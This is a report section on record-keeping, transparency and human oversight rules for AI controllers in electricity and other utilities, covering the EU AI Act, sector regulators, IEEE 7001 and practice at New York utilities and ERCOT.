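Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. According to RGPD's *Article 12*, a page on a data-protection website, the logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, track the system's performance after its sale, and monitor its operation. The logs must also provide a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", but the Act doesn't list what that includes for a grid controller.

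The EU AI Act does list what logs must contain for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. According to the summary in The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12*, these logs must include each period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, wrongly treats that list as the minimum for every high-risk system. A utility that made the same mistake would log who was on shift but might not log the options the system rejected.

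According to the same guide, deployers must keep logs for at least six months. That is long enough if investigators request them soon after an event, but too short for errors that take years to emerge. In the UK flight-planning failure, the manufacturer had left out a safety check when it rewrote the software two years earlier. An investigator needs the version history for the life of the system to find such a change.

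**Article 13** requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. The provider must also supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, its known limits, the circumstances that could make it dangerous, any features that help explain its output, and how to collect and read its logs. These instructions are addressed to the deployer as an organisation, so a provider could satisfy much of Article 13 with a manual that operators have no time to read during an overload.

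The European Commission's *Article 14* applies most directly to the control room. It requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can do five things.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|
| "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, and monitor it for anomalies | How much someone who is not an AI specialist has to understand |
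| "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output too much | Whether overreliance has to fall, and how to measure it |
| "correctly interpret" its output | Whether an explanation must be faithful, and how quickly people must be able to use it |
| Decide not to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output | How much time the overseer must have, and whether they need another action ready |
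| Intervene, or stop it so that it comes to "a halt in a safe state" | Which state is safe if stopping leaves a line overloaded |

All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Act sets no minimum standard for any of them. Two utilities could therefore both comply while their operators accept very different shares of wrong recommendations. Some flexibility is sensible, because the same article has to cover software that screens job applicants and software that protects a gas network.

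The duty on awareness looks particularly weak, because an operator can describe automation bias correctly in training and still accept wrong recommendations at work. Warnings to take care did not improve accuracy in the vehicle experiments. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers, does too little about design and working conditions as its causes, and would be hard to enforce on this point. Regulators can check that a warning exists much more easily than they can check whether it changed operators' decisions.

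The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk AI system the right to ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. It excludes critical infrastructure, which is point 2 of the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. A customer who loses power because an AI tool recommended disconnecting their street therefore has no right to an explanation under this article, although other laws may give them one.

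There is a reasonable case for this exception, because a blackout can affect a million people at once and one good public inquiry would be more useful than a million individual explanations. But the exception makes the logs more important. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the Commission originally relied on the Act's transparency and traceability requirements to give people effective redress. For utility customers, redress depends on whether a regulator or court can obtain a usable record.

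### Which controllers count, and from when

The fixed-logic systems in the three accidents described earlier (MCAS, the San Onofre separation scheme and the UK flight-planning software) would probably all fall outside the Act, so its logging duties would not have applied to them even if they had been in force. The Act's definition, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, covers a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A relay that disconnects a line at a set current does not infer anything in this sense.

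For systems that do count as AI, the relevant category is "safety components" in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in the wording reproduced by Springlex. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Systems used only for non-safety purposes, such as improving performance or convenience, don't count unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

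The Commission also published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing on the guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the utility must also be a "critical entity" for the tool to count as high-risk. National governments assign this status under a separate EU law. The same tool could therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at its smaller neighbour. The table assumes that the utility has this status. The first three rows come from the draft guidelines, and the others are inferences from the rules.

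| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that looks for anomalies in grid stability or load distribution | Yes | Monitors a critical function |
| AI that forecasts demand to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle safety |
| AI that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No | Independent safety systems remain in place |
| Trained model that disconnects customers by itself to protect a line | Probably | Directly prevents damage |
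| Tool that recommends switching plans to an operator | Unclear | Depends on its purpose and on what happens if it is wrong |
| Trained controller in a chemical plant | Not in this category | Chemicals are not on the list, but rules for products such as pressure equipment may apply |

Recommendation tools are the hardest to classify. Among the draft examples, an AI system that gives insights about road traffic without directly changing how it is managed is not high-risk, which suggests that a tool that only gives advice might not be either. But the grid-anomaly system is high-risk, although it may only raise an alert. The other test, whether failure would endanger people, depends on what the operator does with a wrong recommendation. In the experiments described earlier, most participants with enough time still accepted a quarter or more of the wrong advice. This is a reason to doubt that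 trained operators will reliably reject wrong plans, so a provider who argues that such plans are harmless for that reason should have to support the claim with trials in which operators see wrong plans.

As of December 2026, Articles 12 to 14 do not yet apply to anyone. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July regulation postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new date is 2 December 2027 for utilities and other uses on the Act's list, and 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, but it excludes utilities' safety components. Article 4 already applies and requires companies to take measures to develop their staff's understanding of AI. Under the July regulation, they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

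Systems in service before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a whole type and model. If a supplier sells one unit of a controller in November 2027, a utility could install another of the same design in 2029 without these duties. The regulation seems to leave open whether retraining a model on another year's data counts as a significant design change. This matters because retraining can change a controller's actions even when the program around the model stays the same.

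### Rules from energy, nuclear and aviation bodies

Most sector rules are older than trained controllers, and the newer documents on AI are mostly advisory. The main ones come from NERC, the nuclear regulators, Ofgem (Britain's energy regulator) and EASA (the EU's aviation safety agency).

| Document | Binding? | Who needs to understand the system | How anyone tests this |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC's reliability standards | Yes, in the United States | Operators in real time, investigators afterwards | Audits of procedures and records |
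| Ofgem's guidance on ethical AI (2025) | No, but licence conditions still are | Staff and others affected, in proportion to the risk | The company's own assessment |
| Joint paper on AI by the British, Canadian and US nuclear regulators (2024) | No | Designers, operators and regulators | No set test; the plant has to make its safety case |
| NRC's review guidance for control rooms | No, though it guides how staff judge applications | The control-room crew | Trials with crews in a simulator |
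| EASA's guidance on machine learning (2024) | No | Users during operation; engineers and investigators afterwards | Evidence that the applicant gives EASA |

NERC's binding standards already require part of the decision record. PRC-002, on disturbance monitoring, requires owners of important equipment to record when circuit breakers open and close, with clocks accurate to within two milliseconds, and to keep the data available for ten days. TOP-010 requires grid operators to have a way of showing control-room staff the quality of their real-time data and analysis, which would help staff notice a recommendation based on old measurements. But neither standard was written with trained models in mind, and an investigator could receive perfect breaker recordings with no record of the advice that led someone to open the breaker.

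The nuclear industry has the strongest test of whether people can use what a display shows them. When the NRC's staff review a new control room, they expect the applicant to run realistic scenarios with crews in a simulator and measure how well the crews perform. Federal rules also allow only licensed operators to handle the controls of existing US reactors, so a licensed operator would still have to carry out any action a model recommends.

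EASA's guidance distinguishes more clearly than the AI Act between what a pilot or air traffic controller needs explained during operation and what engineers and investigators need before and after it, including recorded data. This makes it harder for a supplier to present a 200-page technical report as an explanation for someone who has 30 seconds. EASA proposed more formal specifications in November 2025. The AI Act's requirements apply to aviation only indirectly, because the July regulation requires the Commission to take them into account when it makes aviation rules.

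### How IEEE 7001 grades transparency

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, extends this separation to five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A system gets a separate grade for each group, on that group's own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. A system with an excellent display but no recorder could therefore score well for users and 0 for investigators.

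For users, the steps are roughly as follows:

1. A manual explains how the system behaves in typical situations.
2. Interactive training lets users practise with it.
3. Users can ask why the system has just done something.
4. Users can ask what it would do in a given situation.
5. The system explains itself continuously and adapts to what the user needs.

For investigators, higher levels on the scale require the system to record more information about its decisions. Certifiers need evidence that the system is safe enough to approve, while lawyers and expert witnesses need to be able to establish who is responsible. The public mostly needs to know that an automated system is present and what it does with information about them. The standard can be used to grade an existing system or to specify a new one. For example, a utility could require bidders to meet level 4 for investigators and level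 3 for users, and reject those that fall short.

The user scale measures whether information is available, not whether people accept fewer wrong recommendations after getting it, so a higher grade doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. A continuous explanation scores highest, but an operator in a hurry may be better off with a one-line explanation and a deadline. More information is nearly always better for investigators, because they can search it at their own pace. A utility should therefore aim for a high grade on the investigators' scale and choose the users' level by testing displays with its own operators.

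### What regulators and utilities do in practice

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of where they use AI within 60 days, along with their AI policies and procedures, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission plans to compare those procedures with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. Utilities will also have to report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The order opened an inquiry, so it is not yet evidence of how well utilities control their systems, although Walton (2026) calls it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*.

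The order defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. This definition could include optimisers and perhaps some fixed logic that the EU definition excludes. The uses that Utility Dive lists are mostly predicting outages and electricity use, inspecting equipment, managing vegetation and serving customers. None is a controller that acts on the grid by itself. The closest is GridCARE, which National Grid uses to find room on the network for large new customers.

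An inventory is a sensible first step, since a regulator can't examine a system it doesn't know about. But a utility could file a complete inventory and excellent policies and still be unable to explain what one of its tools did on a given day. The commission could test this with little effort by asking the utility to reproduce five past recommendations chosen at random. If the utility could reconstruct only half of its recommendations, it would have about a 3% chance of reproducing all five (0.5⁵ = 0.03).

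*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an industry expert who said that the majority of utilities would be unable to work out afterwards what data an AI system had used, what action it had taken and for what reason. The warning is plausible, but it is one expert's opinion, not a survey finding. It also covers AI at utilities in general, including forecasting and maintenance. Some utilities might keep poor records for a maintenance tool but good ones for anything connected to the control room.

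Software at ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, must be reliable, reproducible, interpretable, trustworthy and traceable, according to *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML*, a presentation by two of its staff (Tirupati and Fu, 2025). The reasons they give include keeping the power on, regulatory compliance, legal disputes, financial consequences and data retention. Most of these reasons concern people who will judge a decision later, which may be why the list includes "reproducible" and "traceable" as well as "interpretable".

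The presentation also adopts four principles from NIST, the US standards agency. A system should give explanations, make them meaningful to their audience, make them accurate about how it reached its decision, and identify when it lacks the data or confidence to give a reliable answer. The principles are not binding, and the slides set no thresholds or tests for them. ERCOT was using AI to detect cybersecurity threats and to forecast battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers. The presentation's main example of an explanation shows which factors, such as weather and price, influence that demand. An engineer can compare a forecast with the actual demand the next day, but nobody can observe what would have happened if an operator had rejected a control action. ERCOT's experience with forecasts is therefore limited evidence that the same explanations would be adequate for a controller.

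### Paperwork, and blame for the operator

Requiring explanations may produce documents that nobody uses, and the people assigned to oversee an automated system may end up being blamed when it fails. Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person is watching it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

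Both concerns are realistic in a control room. Article 14 gives the overseer the power to override, but that power is of little use to someone with 50 seconds for a check that takes two minutes. If the operator accepts a recommendation that turns out to be wrong, the utility can point to the training certificate, the manual, the override button and a log entry with the operator's name, each of which makes the error look more like the operator's fault.

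Keeping fewer records would not protect the operator, though, because the operator's name and the word "accepted" may be all that survives. A record that also gives the time available would show that the check was impossible, and whoever decided to rely on the check would then be responsible. The same kind of record could show that another operator had 12 minutes and never opened the simulator. Using the records this way would be fair to both operators, but only if the utility had measured how long the check takes people who do the job.

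A regulator can apply the same reasoning before approving a system. Suppose 1% of a controller's recommendations are wrong. If operators in a simulator catch 70% of the wrong ones before the deadline, 0.3% of all recommendations are wrong and still get through. If the deadline is too short for them to catch any, the full 1% gets through, and the approval step only adds delay. The regulator should let a utility count human approval as a safeguard only to the extent that its operators have caught wrong recommendations in tests with realistic time limits. Where operators can't catch errors in time, the system needs another safeguard, such as an independent limit on what the controller may do.

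This reply only partly answers the objection, because a detailed record of every click also lets managers watch staff. Operators who expect managers to read it may open the simulator for a few seconds to leave a trace. EU law on reporting aviation incidents protects front-line staff from punishment for honest mistakes, though not for gross negligence or deliberate violations, because investigators learn more when people are not afraid to report. A utility could adopt the same rule for decision records and give operators access to their own. An operator who has to account for a decision a year later will remember little about the measurements on the screen, and needs the record at least as much as the regulator does.
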